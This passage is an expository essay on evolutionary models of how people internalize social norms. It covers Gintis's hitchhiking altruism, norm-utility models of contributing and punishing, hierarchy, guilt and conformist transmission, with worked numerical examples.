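The 2 comes from the way children learn. A rare carrier who holds the norm almost certainly has a partner with neither the norm nor the allele. An ordinary couple has two children on average, and this one has 2 × 1.235, or 2.47. Half of them, or 1.235 children, inherit the allele. Each of these is equally likely to take after either parent, so only half learn the norm, and the carrier leaves about 0.62 children who have both. The others who inherit the allele lose 5 per cent of their fitness without any benefit.

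Couples have two children, which makes up for the halving of the genes but not for the further halving when the norm is passed on. The number of people with both the allele and the norm grows only if

½(1 + t)(1 − u) > 1.

An extremely useful norm would remove the normless state. With u at 0.05, t would have to exceed 1.1, which means the norm would more than double its holder's fitness. Other benefits of the capacity to internalize would also remove it if they outweighed the capacity's burden, because u would then be negative and the allele would spread on its own.

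Children might also be more likely to take after the parent who holds the norm. The chance that a child with the allele learns the norm has to be above 1/1.235, or 81 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

The remaining possibility is that like marries like. Suppose people pair with their own type with probability z and at random otherwise. When both parents hold the norm, every child with the allele learns it, and the number of people with both multiplies each generation by

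½(1 + z)(1 + t)(1 − u).

The published formula appears to contain an extra factor of z, which would make the formula equal zero for random mating and contradict the result above. The normless state becomes unstable when z exceeds about 0.62. That is a lot of sorting, but a z of about 0.37 is enough if children of mixed couples learn the norm 70 per cent of the time.

The internalizing state is much more secure. Carriers who lack the norm have lower fitness, and social pressure leads some of them to adopt it. Allele b can persist because selection acts against it only in people with two copies, since people with one copy internalize as well as anyone. For this reason Gintis could prove stability only for a linear approximation to the model, but the internalizing state never broke down in extensive simulations.

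### Adding a norm that benefits other people

Carriers might also internalize an altruistic norm, A, which multiplies their fitness by 1 − s. If s is 0.05, a carrier with both norms has a fitness of 1.235 × 0.95, or 1.173, still well above the fitness of 1 for someone without the allele. Carriers with both norms remain fitter than non-carriers as long as altruism reduces their fitness by less than about 19 per cent, which corresponds to Simon's condition that d must exceed c.

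That explains how people with both norms can do better than people who can't internalize at all. It doesn't explain why carriers would hold the altruistic norm, since a carrier with only the useful norm has the full 1.235. For this Gintis relies on pressure from outside the family, such as gossip, ostracism, ritual and schooling. In a population of altruists, this pressure converts a fraction γ of the carriers who didn't learn the norm at home. Where altruists are less common, it converts proportionally fewer. (Gintis's γ and α have nothing to do with the weights in Alger's theory of personal norms.)

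Let γ be 0.3 and s be 0.05. Among altruists, a rare carrier of the allele who lacks the altruistic norm has 1/0.95 times as many children as the others. Everyone now has the allele, so the extra halving that held back the useful norm no longer occurs. These non-altruists would increase by about 5 per cent per generation if none of their would-be successors adopted the altruistic norm. But 30 per cent do, so the non-altruists' numbers multiply by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, and they die out. The altruistic state is stable if s is less than γ. Rare altruists can also spread among people who hold only the useful norm, because the altruists' numbers multiply by 1 + γ − s, or 1.25.

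So the altruistic norm "hitchhikes" on the useful one. The useful norm keeps the allele for internalizing norms in the population, and social pressure leads carriers to internalize the altruistic norm too.

All of this pressure favours altruism, since nobody in the model promotes selfishness. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis 2001) had already shown why this matters. In its model, which had no genes, the selfish norm always drove out the altruistic one if influence from outside the family was absent or favoured selfishness. The same mathematics also applied to norms that harm their followers, such as wasteful rituals and useless remedies for illness. These norms can last if enough respected people promote them, whether or not they benefit anyone else.

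### When people notice who does better

So far, people in the model never reconsider what they have learned. In 1961 the sociologist Dennis Wrong criticized this "oversocialized" view of people, and Gintis accepts that they sometimes treat compliance as a strategic choice. He therefore lets carriers switch norms. With probability α, a carrier meets a random member of the population and adopts that person's norms if they bring higher fitness.

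Altruists can now turn into non-altruists. The altruistic state is stable only if

α < (γ − s)/(1 − γ),

which is about 0.36 with the numbers above. The non-altruistic state, in which everyone holds just the useful norm, is stable if

α > (γ − s)/(1 + γ − s),

which is 0.2. If α is below 0.2, altruism spreads from a small beginning, and if it is above 0.36, altruism collapses. In between, both states are stable and the outcome depends on where the population starts.

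These conditions favour altruism that takes little fitness from the altruist. If contributing to a common project takes away 40 per cent of a person's fitness, a norm of always contributing can't survive when γ is 0.3. But a norm of punishing free riders may survive, because people share the work and seldom have to do it. Gintis assumes that punishment takes as much fitness from a free rider as contributing would have, and that the punishers together lose the same amount. If 80 per cent of the group punish and 5 per cent free ride, each punisher loses 0.05 × 0.4/0.8, or 2.5 per cent of fitness.

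This offers an answer to the second-order free rider problem. Punishers do slightly worse than second-order free riders, but social pressure more than replaces the losses. But it works only once punishers are common. If 5 per cent of the group punished and the rest were free riders, the same formula would require each punisher to give up more than seven times their fitness.

### Which norms the groups ended up with

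The mathematics so far does not require the hitchhiking norm to help anybody. Gintis argues that harmful norms become rare because groups that hold them grow more slowly or fail, and he tested this in a simulation of 256 groups, each starting with 100 members.

Every group received its own version of the altruistic norm. If everyone in the group followed it, each member's fitness could rise or fall by as much as 1. The groups also differed at random in s, γ, α and z. In a typical run, 5 per cent of each group moved to a neighbouring group every round, and migrants dropped their altruistic norm on arrival, which put altruism at a disadvantage. When a group became too small, a copy of another group took its place.

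The runs always settled within 100 rounds. Altruists made up more than 85 per cent of the population, up from 10 per cent at the start, and no group with an antisocial norm survived. The surviving norms added more than 0.9 to members' fitness on average, close to the maximum. Groups without internalization soon disappeared unless more than a fifth of each group migrated every round.

Gintis says the critical assumption is that the useful norm benefits its holder enough to invade a normless population. It also helped that 22 of the 100 members of every group started with both the allele and the useful norm, so the simulation doesn't show that a handful of mutants could start the process. Altruists initially gave up at most 10 per cent of their fitness, while the best norms could double the fitness of everyone in a group that followed them, so it is not surprising that groups with helpful norms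 outgrew the others.

Samuel Bowles and Gintis used more modest numbers in chapter 10 of their 2011 book *A Cooperative Species*. *Socialization*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, describes their version. The useful norm, such as "Be clean!", raises fitness by 6 per cent, while the allele lowers it by 1 per cent and the altruistic norm by 3 per cent. A group of only altruists is just 5 per cent fitter on average than a group with none. People are also less likely to switch norms when the difference in fitness is small, instead of switching whenever there is any difference.

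The simulation had 1,000 groups of 36 people, and 95 per cent of the population started without the allele. Every generation, a quarter of each group migrated and a tenth of the groups fought a neighbour, with the loser copying the winner. Altruists bore the burden of the institutions that taught altruism and discouraged people from switching. After about 200 generations, the altruistic norm had either vanished or reached 50 to 75 per cent of the population. It always succeeded if at least 2 per cent of people held it at the start.

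Social pressure was much weaker than in the 2003 simulation, with γ at about 0.08 instead of at least 0.45, presumably because maintaining it now reduced fitness. But 0.08 is still more than the 0.03 that altruists lose by following the norm. The new numbers also make individual advantage matter less and competition between groups matter more. A person with the allele and both norms has a fitness of 1.06 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 1.018, which is less than 2 per cent higher than that of someone who can't internalize norms, even before subtracting the fitness lost to maintaining institutions.

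### Keeping the useful norms and ignoring the rest

In these models, a mutant who internalized only the useful norms would do better than everyone else. With Gintis's original numbers, its fitness would be 1.235, compared with 1.173 for an indiscriminate internalizer. That 5 per cent advantage per generation is large by evolutionary standards and ought to remove altruism from the population.

Gintis raises this objection himself. He replies that norms are cultural, so they have no fixed features by which a gene could recognize the altruistic ones. If some altruistic norms did share such a feature, they would die out, but a society has so many norms that others would replace them. The ability to recognize altruistic norms would also be complex, and every mutation leading to it would have to be an improvement. He adds that useful and altruistic norms are mixed together. For example, many people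 have believed that immoral acts cause disease, as poor hygiene does.

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, find such indiscriminate learning implausible. They point out that many altruistic acts obviously take up time, mean passing up something worth having or put a life at risk. A customer at the egg stall, for example, can see without a special gene that paying leaves them with less money. They think people are more likely to copy others when they know only a little about the options.

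But an obvious immediate sacrifice is weak evidence that a norm is bad for the person who follows it. Storing grain for the winter means eating less in the autumn, and learning to hunt takes years of practice before it provides any food. Someone who rejected every norm that was unpleasant to follow would lose the most useful ones. The reply is strongest where useful and altruistic conduct look alike. Gintis's own example is honesty, which usually benefits the honest person, so people can easily go from being honest because it is useful to being honest on principle. The reply is weaker for going to war, because the danger makes it hard to mistake for prudent conduct.

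The mutant doesn't have to be very good at telling norms apart. If it rejects every altruistic norm, it can sometimes reject the useful norm by mistake and still come out ahead. With t at 0.3 and s at 0.05, it does so as long as it makes that mistake less than 22 per cent of the time. With the numbers from the 2011 book, it can be wrong 53 per cent of the time, because altruism there cancels about half the useful norm's benefit. The hitchhiking explanation is much easier to defend when altruism is a small part of a large and valuable education.

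Gintis's own addition to the model makes his reply harder to accept. People who switch to more successful norms are doing roughly what the mutant would do, and they only need to see who is better off. A higher α benefits the individuals who have it. In the 2003 simulation, though, α was a trait of the whole group, so a more discerning person couldn't spread it within the group through their children. The average α fell from 25 per cent to 9 per cent, which Gintis attributes to successful groups replacing failed ones. His claim that his explanation of altruism doesn't depend on selection between groups is true of the stability conditions, which take α as given. In the simulation, however, competition between groups kept people from becoming too discerning.

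### Whether the benefit is real

Both Simon and Gintis assume that being open to norms benefits a person overall. Odouard and colleagues note that this assumes an outside benefit to conforming, and their own model does not include one. *Simon's Selection Theory* examines a related assumption in Simon's argument, that social organizations know better than individuals. If a society mostly teaches things that are false or that serve its rulers, d could be smaller than c, and selection would favour people who are hard to teach.

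The defence rests on the claim that inherited goals lag behind a changing environment. Gintis's equations don't model that lag, because the environment in them never changes and a fixed number, t, stands in for the whole argument. Closing the gap also may not require new goals. Someone who wants to stay healthy and trusts the village elders will boil their drinking water if the elders advise it, without feeling guilty about dirty water. Better beliefs would be enough in such cases. Internalization adds something only where people know what would be good for them and still don't want to do it, or where they are too young to understand the reasons.

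In a later version of the account, *Gene–culture coevolution and the nature of human sociality*, Gintis (2011) suggests that the capacity to internalize evolved when human culture became so complex that learning it took all of childhood. Preparing food safely or hunting well brings a child no immediate reward, so elders had to impose the lessons. Children who responded to praise and scolding had more descendants than those who didn't. Once the capacity had evolved, elders could also use it to teach moral norms.

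This gives t a definite source and explains why a child couldn't just comply instrumentally, since the benefits are years away. It doesn't explain why the openness lasts into adulthood, or why adults keep the values they learned as children once they can judge the results for themselves.

### Copying a norm and caring about it

Gintis writes of guilt, shame and loss of self-esteem, but none of these feelings appears in his equations. In the model, a carrier of the internalization allele acquires a norm from a parent or society, follows it, and may later copy someone more successful. The mathematics would be the same if the allele produced strong habits, or a mistaken belief that honesty always benefits the honest person.

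This may not affect how the behaviour survives, but it matters for predicting when people will follow the norm. People in the model don't weigh a norm against the sacrifice it requires on a particular occasion. Someone with the altruistic norm loses s whether or not anyone is watching and whatever the others do. Gintis acknowledges that in real interactions the payoff from selfishness may depend on how many altruists there are. Letting people switch norms answers part of Wrong's criticism, but a person who switches abandons the norm altogether, so the model can't represent someone who values honesty and still cheats when the temptation is great enough.

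*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* includes that conflict in each decision. The weight that individuals in the model put on norms starts at zero and can evolve. Most end up with intermediate weights, though some simulations also produce a few people who will make any sacrifice for their group and a few who are unaffected by norms.

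## Internalization as an answer to punishment

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson model people who weigh norms against material payoff when deciding whether to contribute and whether to punish those who don't. Their simulations suggest that it is easier to explain how people came to punish on principle than how they came to contribute on principle.

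Gavrilets and colleagues use the term "norm-utility models" for models in which feelings about norms are part of what people try to maximize. In an early one by the economist George Akerlof, people who break a norm lose reputation in proportion to how many others believe in it, which can keep the norm going even though following it leaves people materially worse off. Akerlof took feelings about norms as given, whereas Gavrilets and Richerson let them evolve.

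### Two decisions and one weight

In each round a person decides whether to contribute, x, and whether to punish free riders, y. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the version that Kido and Takezawa rebuilt for *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, the utility function amounts to

U = (1 − w)π(x, y) + w(v₁x + v₂y).

Here v₁ is the value the group's norm puts on contributing, and v₂ is the value it puts on punishing. A group that admires generosity but dislikes people who tell on others has a high v₁ and a low v₂. Both values are fixed and the same for everybody, while the weight w differs from person to person and evolves.

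People use this function in two kinds of collective problem. In the first, a group struggles against nature, for example by hunting large animals or driving off predators. The benefit rises with the group's total effort X, perhaps as X/(X + H), where H is the effort that produces half the maximum benefit. One group's success doesn't reduce any other group's benefit.

In the second, groups compete with each other, for example over territory. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, use this version and give each member a payoff of

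π = bX/X̄ − cx,

where X̄ is the average effort across all groups, b scales the benefit and c is what a contributor gives up. If six people contribute in one group and the average group has four contributors, everyone in the first group receives 1.5b. If all the other groups then catch up, everyone receives b again but more people are giving up c.

The average of X/X̄ across groups is always 1, so contributing in this second problem only moves benefits from one group to another. When b and c are both 1, as in the simulations by Lozano and colleagues, the average payoff is 0 if everybody contributes and 0.9 if only one person in ten does. A norm of contributing therefore helps a group against its rivals but lowers the population's average payoff.

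### Forty rounds and a new generation

Lozano and colleagues kept the 2017 model's rules for revising decisions, calculating fitness and reproducing, and chose similar parameter values. Their population has 500 groups, with 8 people each in some simulations and 24 in others. Weights start between 0 and 0.05, and everyone makes their first decision at random, with even odds.

A generation lasts forty rounds. After each round, each person has a 75 per cent chance of reconsidering their choice. One time in ten, those who reconsider pick at random. Otherwise, they pick whatever would bring them the highest utility if everyone else did the same as last time. Modellers call this myopic optimization, because people ignore how their choices affect what others do next. As a result, nobody punishes free riders to make them contribute later. People punish only if the value they put on punishing outweighs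 what they immediately lose by it.

At the end of the generation, a person's fitness is

1 + (average payoff per round) − 0.1(1 − w) − 0.1w.

The first deduction stands for the effort of working out what is profitable, and the second stands for the burden of internalizing norms. Because the two are equal, everyone loses 0.1 whatever their weight.

Selection then acts both between and within groups. Each new group descends from an old one, chosen with probability proportional to its total effort over the forty rounds. Within a group, people become parents in proportion to their fitness. Children inherit a parent's weight, apart from random mutations, and half of them move to other groups. A simulation runs for 10,000 rounds, or 250 generations.

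Selection within a group tends to weaken norm internalization, but selection between groups can strengthen it. The outcome depends on how much internalizers give up and how much extra effort their group makes because of them.

### A few people who punish on principle

In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour much more, when the group's norm promoted punishing free riders. Norms that promoted only contributions were not effective. Kido and Takezawa's replication broadly confirmed this pattern.

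In a public goods game with ten players, each contributor loses 0.7 on balance. Each punisher fines every free rider 0.25 and loses 0.1 per fine.

Suppose first that the norm attaches value only to contributing (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0). Nobody punishes, and people contribute only if their weight is above 0.41. If three of the ten have such a weight, they earn −0.1 each while the other seven earn 0.9. The fitness formula then gives each of the three a fitness of 0.8 and each of the others 1.8. The internalizers' share of the group falls from 30 per cent to 16 per cent in one generation, and the group makes only three tenths of the effort it could.

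Now suppose that the norm values only punishing, with v₁ at 0 and v₂ at 1. Someone who sees f free riders will punish them if w is more than (1 − w) × 0.1f, or

w > 0.1f/(1 + 0.1f).

This requires a weight above 0.47 when there are nine free riders. Suppose four people have a weight of 0.5, the other six have a weight of zero, and nobody contributes at first. The four fine everyone, including each other. Each of them loses 0.9 by fining nine people and 0.75 in fines from the other three punishers, ending the round at −1.65. The other six pay four fines each and end at −1.

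Everyone then reconsiders. Free riding again would bring fines of 1 for each of the six non-punishers and 0.75 for each of the four punishers, while contributing loses them only 0.7. From the second round on, all ten contribute and earn 2, and nobody is fined. Over forty rounds, the punishers average 1.91 and the others 1.93, and the punishers' share of the group falls from 40 to 39.9 per cent. The group makes more than three times the effort of the group with three contributors, so it is more than three times as likely to be the ancestor of a new group.

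Someone who internalizes a norm of contributing loses 0.7 every round and changes only their own behaviour, whereas someone who internalizes a norm of punishing free riders changes the whole group's behaviour. The punisher's losses are large only until the others start contributing, though small losses remain because people make mistakes. If people choose at random one time in ten, about 5 per cent of them will be free riding by accident at any moment, and a punisher will lose about 0.045 per round by fining them, which is about a fifteenth of the 0.7 lost by contributing.

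Second-order free riders therefore do slightly better than punishers in the same group. Internalization keeps punishers punishing despite this disadvantage, which is small enough for differences between groups to outweigh. Dutta (2021), in *The whip and the Bible*, similarly argues that people who have internalized a norm will monitor honestly even when doing so leaves them slightly worse off.

The example starts with four people at a weight of 0.5, whereas the simulations start with everyone below 0.05. Two features of the model help weights rise from that level. A weight too low to change any decision doesn't affect fitness, so mutations can raise it by chance without selection lowering it again. Also, because first decisions are random, about half of a new group contributes in the first round. A person needs a weight of 0.33 to punish five free riders but only 0.09 to punish one. A group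 that happens to start with few free riders can therefore enforce contributions even if its members care only a little about the norm.

### Why most weights are moderate

Gavrilets and Richerson call the small minorities at the two extremes "oversocialized" and "undersocialized". Most people in their simulations ended up in between.

The reason may lie in the formula for punishing, under which someone with a weight of 0.2 will punish one or two free riders but not three. In a group where nearly everyone contributes, this person behaves exactly like someone with a weight of 0.9. They differ only when cooperation has broken down. The person with the lower weight then stops punishing, while the other goes on fining nine people and losing 0.9 every round, perhaps alone and with no effect. Selection can favour weights high enough to deal with the occasional free rider, but there is little advantage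 in a weight so high that a person keeps punishing when it can't restore cooperation.

People with a weight of zero also fit in easily in a well-policed group, because the fines make them contribute.

The model is less helpful for explaining the customer on the empty road, because its punishers can see every free rider. The kind of norm that most easily starts internalization produces people who want to punish, and they contribute because others would punish them if they didn't. If the norm also values contributing, internalizers may contribute when alone, but with a moderate weight on the norm they do so only when they give up little. If v₁ is 1, someone with a weight of 0.2 would give up 0.2 when unobserved, but not 0.7.

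When weights are moderate, the effect of a policy also depends on the people it applies to. With two punishers in the ten-player game, a person needs a weight above 0.17 to contribute. Two punishers could therefore secure full cooperation in a population where the average weight is 0.3 but none where it is 0.1. Gavrilets, quoted by NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where he worked, said such models can help explain why institutions borrowed from another country often fail.

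Punishing others is also weak evidence that people have internalized a norm. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a model by Damon Centola and others in which people punish violations of a norm they privately dislike because they fear what others would do to them if they didn't. Turning these false enforcers into sincere believers can make the norm collapse, because sincere believers punish only when they see a need for it and stop once everyone complies, whereas false enforcers continue as long as they feel social pressure. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, people value punishing for its own sake, so they remain ready to punish after free riding has almost disappeared.

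### Fights over the product

Lozano and colleagues removed punishment and added robbery. After each round of collective action, each person picks an opponent from their own group, and the two fight over what they just received. The winner takes the loser's share and gains a point of rank, while the loser loses a point. The person with the higher rank wins nine times out of ten.

People know that they may be robbed, so those of low rank care less about material payoff. For a person of rank r, the utility function is

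U = (1 − w)F(r)π + wx, where F(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r/2)).

F is close to 0 for someone at the bottom, 0.5 at rank zero and close to 1 at the top. If a person gives up 0.7 by contributing, someone at rank 6 needs a weight above 0.40 to contribute. The threshold is 0.26 at rank zero and only 0.03 at rank −6. It is lower at lower ranks because people who expect to lose most of what they get have little to gain by free riding.

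Everyone started at rank zero. When ranks could rise and fall without limit in groups of eight, early winners kept winning and nobody changed places. About half the population contributed, and the other half lived off those contributions. Internalization stayed very low because the people it might have suited were poor and almost never had children.

Lozano and colleagues attribute the contributions of the lower half to material interest. But F multiplies the payoffs from contributing and from free riding equally, so under this utility function it cannot change the decision of someone with a weight of exactly zero. It can easily change the decision of someone with a weight of 0.05, and there were plenty of such people. Some of the contributions that look self-interested may therefore come from people with a very slight conscience and nothing to lose.

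When Lozano and colleagues confined ranks to between zero and the size of the group, most people in groups of eight were at the very top or the very bottom, but a few lucky or unlucky fights could move them from one to the other. Rank no longer had much effect on lifetime payoff. The average weight rose to about 0.4, and between 70 and 90 per cent of people contributed, so these societies were both hierarchical and cooperative. In groups of 24, rank again had more effect on payoffs, weights were lower, and contributions fell back towards 50 per cent over each generation.

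In a third version, ranks faded towards zero over time. Faster fading made people more equal. In groups of eight, it also increased both contributions and internalization, and almost everyone contributed when ranks lost at least half their value each round. In groups of 24, people contributed at high rates however fast ranks faded, but faster fading reduced internalization. So even within one model, a high rate of cooperation is a poor indicator of how far people have internalized the norm.

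Lozano and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy in which people change places can serve the same purpose as punishment, though it would work differently. Fines make contributing more profitable by comparison because only free riders pay them. Robbery in the hierarchy affects contributors and free riders alike, and it makes people at the bottom less interested in profit.

### Guilt that levels off and guilt that keeps rising

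In these models people either contribute or don't, so every lapse they might feel guilty about is the same size. Many real norms set an amount, and people can fall short by a little or a lot. Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve studied such norms in *Internalizing Cooperative Norms in Group-Structured Populations* (2021). In their model, guilt motivates people to follow a norm, and this motivation evolves together with the norm.

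Akçay and Van Cleve found that the outcome depends on how guilt grows with the size of the shortfall. Guilt that eventually levels off can support internalization without external punishment. Guilt that keeps escalating needs external punishment, but with it produces stronger norms and more cooperation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of guilt differ. Suppose people can contribute any amount and lose 0.7 for each unit they contribute. Let d be how far someone falls short of the norm. One person feels guilt of 0.7d², which grows without limit as d increases. The other feels guilt of 2d/(1 + d), which never exceeds 2. Each contributes the amount that minimizes the sum of material loss and guilt.

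| Norm asks for | Rising guilt if they give nothing | They give | Levelling guilt if they give nothing | They give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.20 | 3.5 | 1.60 | 0 |

With rising guilt, a small shortfall hardly hurts. The person increases their contribution until giving a little more would relieve less guilt than the extra amount is worth to them, which happens at a shortfall of 0.5 whatever the required contribution. With levelling guilt, the first part of the shortfall hurts most, so giving only part is never worthwhile. The person gives in full if the required contribution is below about 1.86 and gives nothing if it is higher. At the egg stall, a customer with rising guilt always puts slightly less than the price in the tin, even if the farmer has doubled it.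 A customer with levelling guilt pays a fair price in full but takes the eggs without paying if the price is far too high.

This difference probably explains much of the evolutionary result. Someone with rising guilt loses more as the norm becomes stricter, from 1.05 when it requires 2 units to 2.45 when it requires 4, while neighbours without a conscience lose nothing. Someone with levelling guilt never loses more than 1.3, because beyond that point they stop contributing. If the population is structured so that contributors share some of the benefits among themselves, those benefits can make up for a limited loss.

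External punishment reduces the disadvantage of rising guilt. Suppose the norm is to give 2 units and others fine people 0.5 for each unit of shortfall. A person without a conscience gives nothing and pays a fine of 1. A person with rising guilt now gives 1.86 and loses a total of 1.37, including a small fine. The fine shrinks the gap between their losses from 1.05 to 0.37, and a fine above 0.7 per unit eliminates it because everyone then gives in full. Once punishment has made the disadvantage of rising guilt small enough, the group can keep raising its norm and people's contributions will follow. With a fine of 0.5, people with levelling guilt would also give much more than before, but they would still give up if the norm exceeded 9 units.

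### Norms that can change

Odouard and colleagues object that the strength of the norm is set from outside in both the 2017 model and the model with fights. Selection determines how much people care about the norm, but the modellers choose the norm and the value it assigns to each action. The objection is serious because the easiest route to internalization requires a norm that places value on punishing (v₂), and the 2017 model doesn't explain why a group would have that kind of norm instead of one that places no value on it.

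In some norm-utility models, the norm can change too. Gavrilets and colleagues describe one by Calabuig and others, in which people contribute to a public good and each has a personal norm about how much to give. They compromise between this norm and the amount that would benefit them most materially. They then adjust the norm towards what they and others gave, partly because it is uncomfortable to believe one thing and do another.

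Suppose everyone's norm is to give 1, but each person would do best materially by giving 0.3. If they compromise halfway, they give 0.65. If their norm then moves halfway towards that amount, it drops to 0.83. After ten rounds it is about 0.34. In the long run, the average norm in this model equals the average of the amounts that are materially best for individuals. Letting people revise the norm therefore removes the sacrifice they made as a group, which is what made internalization puzzling.

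An authority can prevent this. Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, models people whose actions, attitudes and beliefs about each other change together. He predicts that a group's long-term averages depend mostly on a balance between material payoffs and the values an external authority promotes. In the example above, if a priest or teacher also moved everyone's norm a quarter of the way back towards 1 each round, the norm would settle at 0.65 and people would give about 0.48. This only partly answers the objection, because the authority's values still come from outside.

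A norm can also persist or grow without an authority if some people get enough satisfaction from giving. Gavrilets and colleagues cite Ofer Azar's model of restaurant tips, in which diners care about the money, the pleasure of tipping and how far they are from the average tip. Suppose that each percentage point tipped lowers a diner's satisfaction by 1 unit, and that tipping d points away from the average lowers it by 0.05d². A diner who gets no pleasure from tipping tips ten points below the average, or nothing if the average is under ten. A diner who gets 1.5 units of pleasure per point tips five points above it. If half the diners are of each kind, an average tip of 20 per cent gradually falls to 5 per cent and stays there, with half the diners leaving 10 per cent and half leaving nothing. If the diners who enjoy tipping get 2.5 units per point instead, the average rises without limit.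 The diners' choices determine the expected tip, but the model assumes their pleasure in tipping and doesn't explain it.

Zimmaro and colleagues also let the weight people place on norms evolve. In their 2025 model, people copy the preferences, actions and beliefs of those with higher total utility. Each person chooses whether to cooperate and says publicly whether cooperating is right. People get norm utility from acting on what they say and from agreeing with others.

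The model does not assume that the norm will be cooperative. Populations could settle on believing in and practising either cooperation or defection. Zimmaro and colleagues call a culture tight if people behave in line with widely held beliefs. Both of these populations are as tight as possible, so a strong shared norm does not guarantee that people benefit each other. When the researchers made cooperation require a greater sacrifice relative to its benefit, people cooperated less and populations became more divided. Populations also became tighter, although one passage of the paper describes tightness as decreasing.

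In some simulations the population split into two groups. One example is a game between two neighbours whose shared driveway is blocked by snow. Clearing it is worth 1.5 to each of them and takes 1 unit of work, which they share if both help. With these numbers, about 65 per cent of people ended up with a norm weight close to 1 and almost always helped, while about a third had a weight close to zero and almost never did. In the 2017 model, by contrast, the weights were moderate.

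The proportions follow from how success is defined. The helpers act on their beliefs, which gives them close to the maximum norm utility of 1. The others get 1.5 whenever their neighbour does the work, so their average is 1.5 times the share of people who help. The two groups are equally satisfied when two thirds of the population help, which is close to the simulated result. The same reasoning explains why cooperation became less common when the benefit and the work increased in proportion, a result Zimmaro and colleagues call paradoxical. The increase raised material rewards without making it more satisfying to follow a norm.

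When two thirds of the population help, helpers have an average material payoff of 0.83 and the others have 1. If people copied those with more resources instead of those who were more satisfied, helping would decline until only half the population helped, and both groups would then earn 0.75.

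## Conformity first, norms afterwards

In the model by Gavrilets and Richerson, people care about what their group holds to be right. Another explanation starts with what most of the group does. On this view, humans evolved a preference for copying the majority because the majority is usually right about practical matters, such as what to eat or when to plant. They then applied this preference to sharing, fighting and paying for eggs, where conforming can leave a person worse off. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. A standard example is feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped birds fly.

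### Why the majority is worth copying

Suppose villagers have to decide whether to plant before or after the first rains. Each judges from experience and is right 60 per cent of the time. A newcomer who copies one villager at random is also right 60 per cent of the time. If the villagers make their mistakes independently, asking five and following the majority raises this to 68 per cent, and asking 25 raises it to 85 per cent, because the mistakes tend to cancel out.

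When most people are wrong, following the majority makes a person more likely to be wrong too. If the climate has just changed and each villager is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five villagers is right 41 per cent of the time. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, raised this objection to an early model of conformity. He argued that if conformity were strong enough to keep neighbouring groups different, it would also stop people from adopting better practices after a change.

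Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated populations in which the best behaviour could change between generations. People tried to work out the best behaviour for themselves and imitated the previous generation when the evidence was too weak. Their genes determined how often they imitated and how strongly they favoured the more common behaviour when they did. If 60 per cent of people practise a behaviour, imitation without this conformist bias keeps it at 60 per cent in the next generation, whereas imitation with the bias might raise it to 65 per cent.

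Almost everyone in these populations started out as an individual learner with no conformist bias. Conformity still evolved to nearly its full strength when the environment changed in one generation out of five, and to about 80 per cent of its maximum when it changed in two out of five. People did imitate less in unstable environments, relying on imitation 67 per cent of the time when changes were rare but only 20 per cent when the environment changed in three generations out of ten. After a change, individual learners could discover the new best behaviour and make it common again, so copying the majority remained useful for everyone else.

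In some models, including work by Eriksson and Coultas cited in *Why humans might help strangers*, other ways of learning from people beat conformity. Even if the informational argument is right, it doesn't extend to the public goods game. Contributing loses a newcomer 0.7 whatever the others do, so the fact that most people contribute doesn't show that contributing is the better choice for the newcomer.

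### From copying to cooperating

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, asked what happens when people bring this habit into a public goods game anyway. People in their model copy both the successful and the majority. Let s be the share of people who contribute and k the strength of conformity relative to copying the successful, from 0 to 1. Each round of copying changes s by

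s(1 − s)[(1 − k)D + k(2s − 1)],

where D is the payoff advantage of contributing, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The conformist term, k(2s − 1), favours contributing when more than half the group contributes and free riding when fewer do.

Without punishment, D is −1, so when nearly everyone contributes, the bracket is about −(1 − k) + k. This is positive only if k is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider conformity that strong very unlikely, because it would prevent people from ever replacing an established practice with a better one.

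Conformity far too weak to make people contribute can still keep them punishing, and the threat of fines then makes them contribute. When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, punishers lose only what it takes to fine the few who slip up. The k needed to sustain punishment is roughly the rate of mistakes times what a punisher loses per fine, divided by what the fined person loses. In the ten-player game, a punisher gives up 0.1 to fine someone 0.25. If people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, k has to be only about 0.05 × 0.1/0.25, or 0.02.

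If conformity (k) is even weaker, people can also punish those who fail to punish, as in Axelrod's meta-norms. They need to do this only when one person mistakenly fails to contribute and another mistakenly fails to punish, so they lose even less by doing it. With enough levels of punishment, any amount of conformity will sustain the top level, and each level then supports the one below, so a finite number of levels is enough. However, if conformity is very weak, people have to punish others several steps removed from the original offence, and it is not obvious that they do.

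Henrich and Boyd accept that this result is a side effect that is bad for a person's genes. They add that conformity might never have evolved if cooperative dilemmas had been the only problem people faced. They argue that selection couldn't easily switch conformity off for such dilemmas because they take too many forms, including harvest rituals, irrigation, voting and sharing meat. Gintis defended indiscriminate internalization in much the same way, and Odouard and colleagues' objection that many sacrifices are obvious applies to both arguments.

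Their equation also describes what people copy, not what they care about. A customer who pays for eggs because most people pay may feel no guilt about taking them without paying. Conformity counts as internalization only if the customer wants to act like the others.

### Giving conformity a head start

Kido and Takezawa modeled conformity as such a motive in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*. In their model, each person inherits a second weight, here called the conformity weight, alongside the internalization weight w. It measures how much the person wants to act as others in the group did in the previous round, whether by contributing or free riding, and by punishing or not. The higher either weight is, the less material payoff matters to the person.

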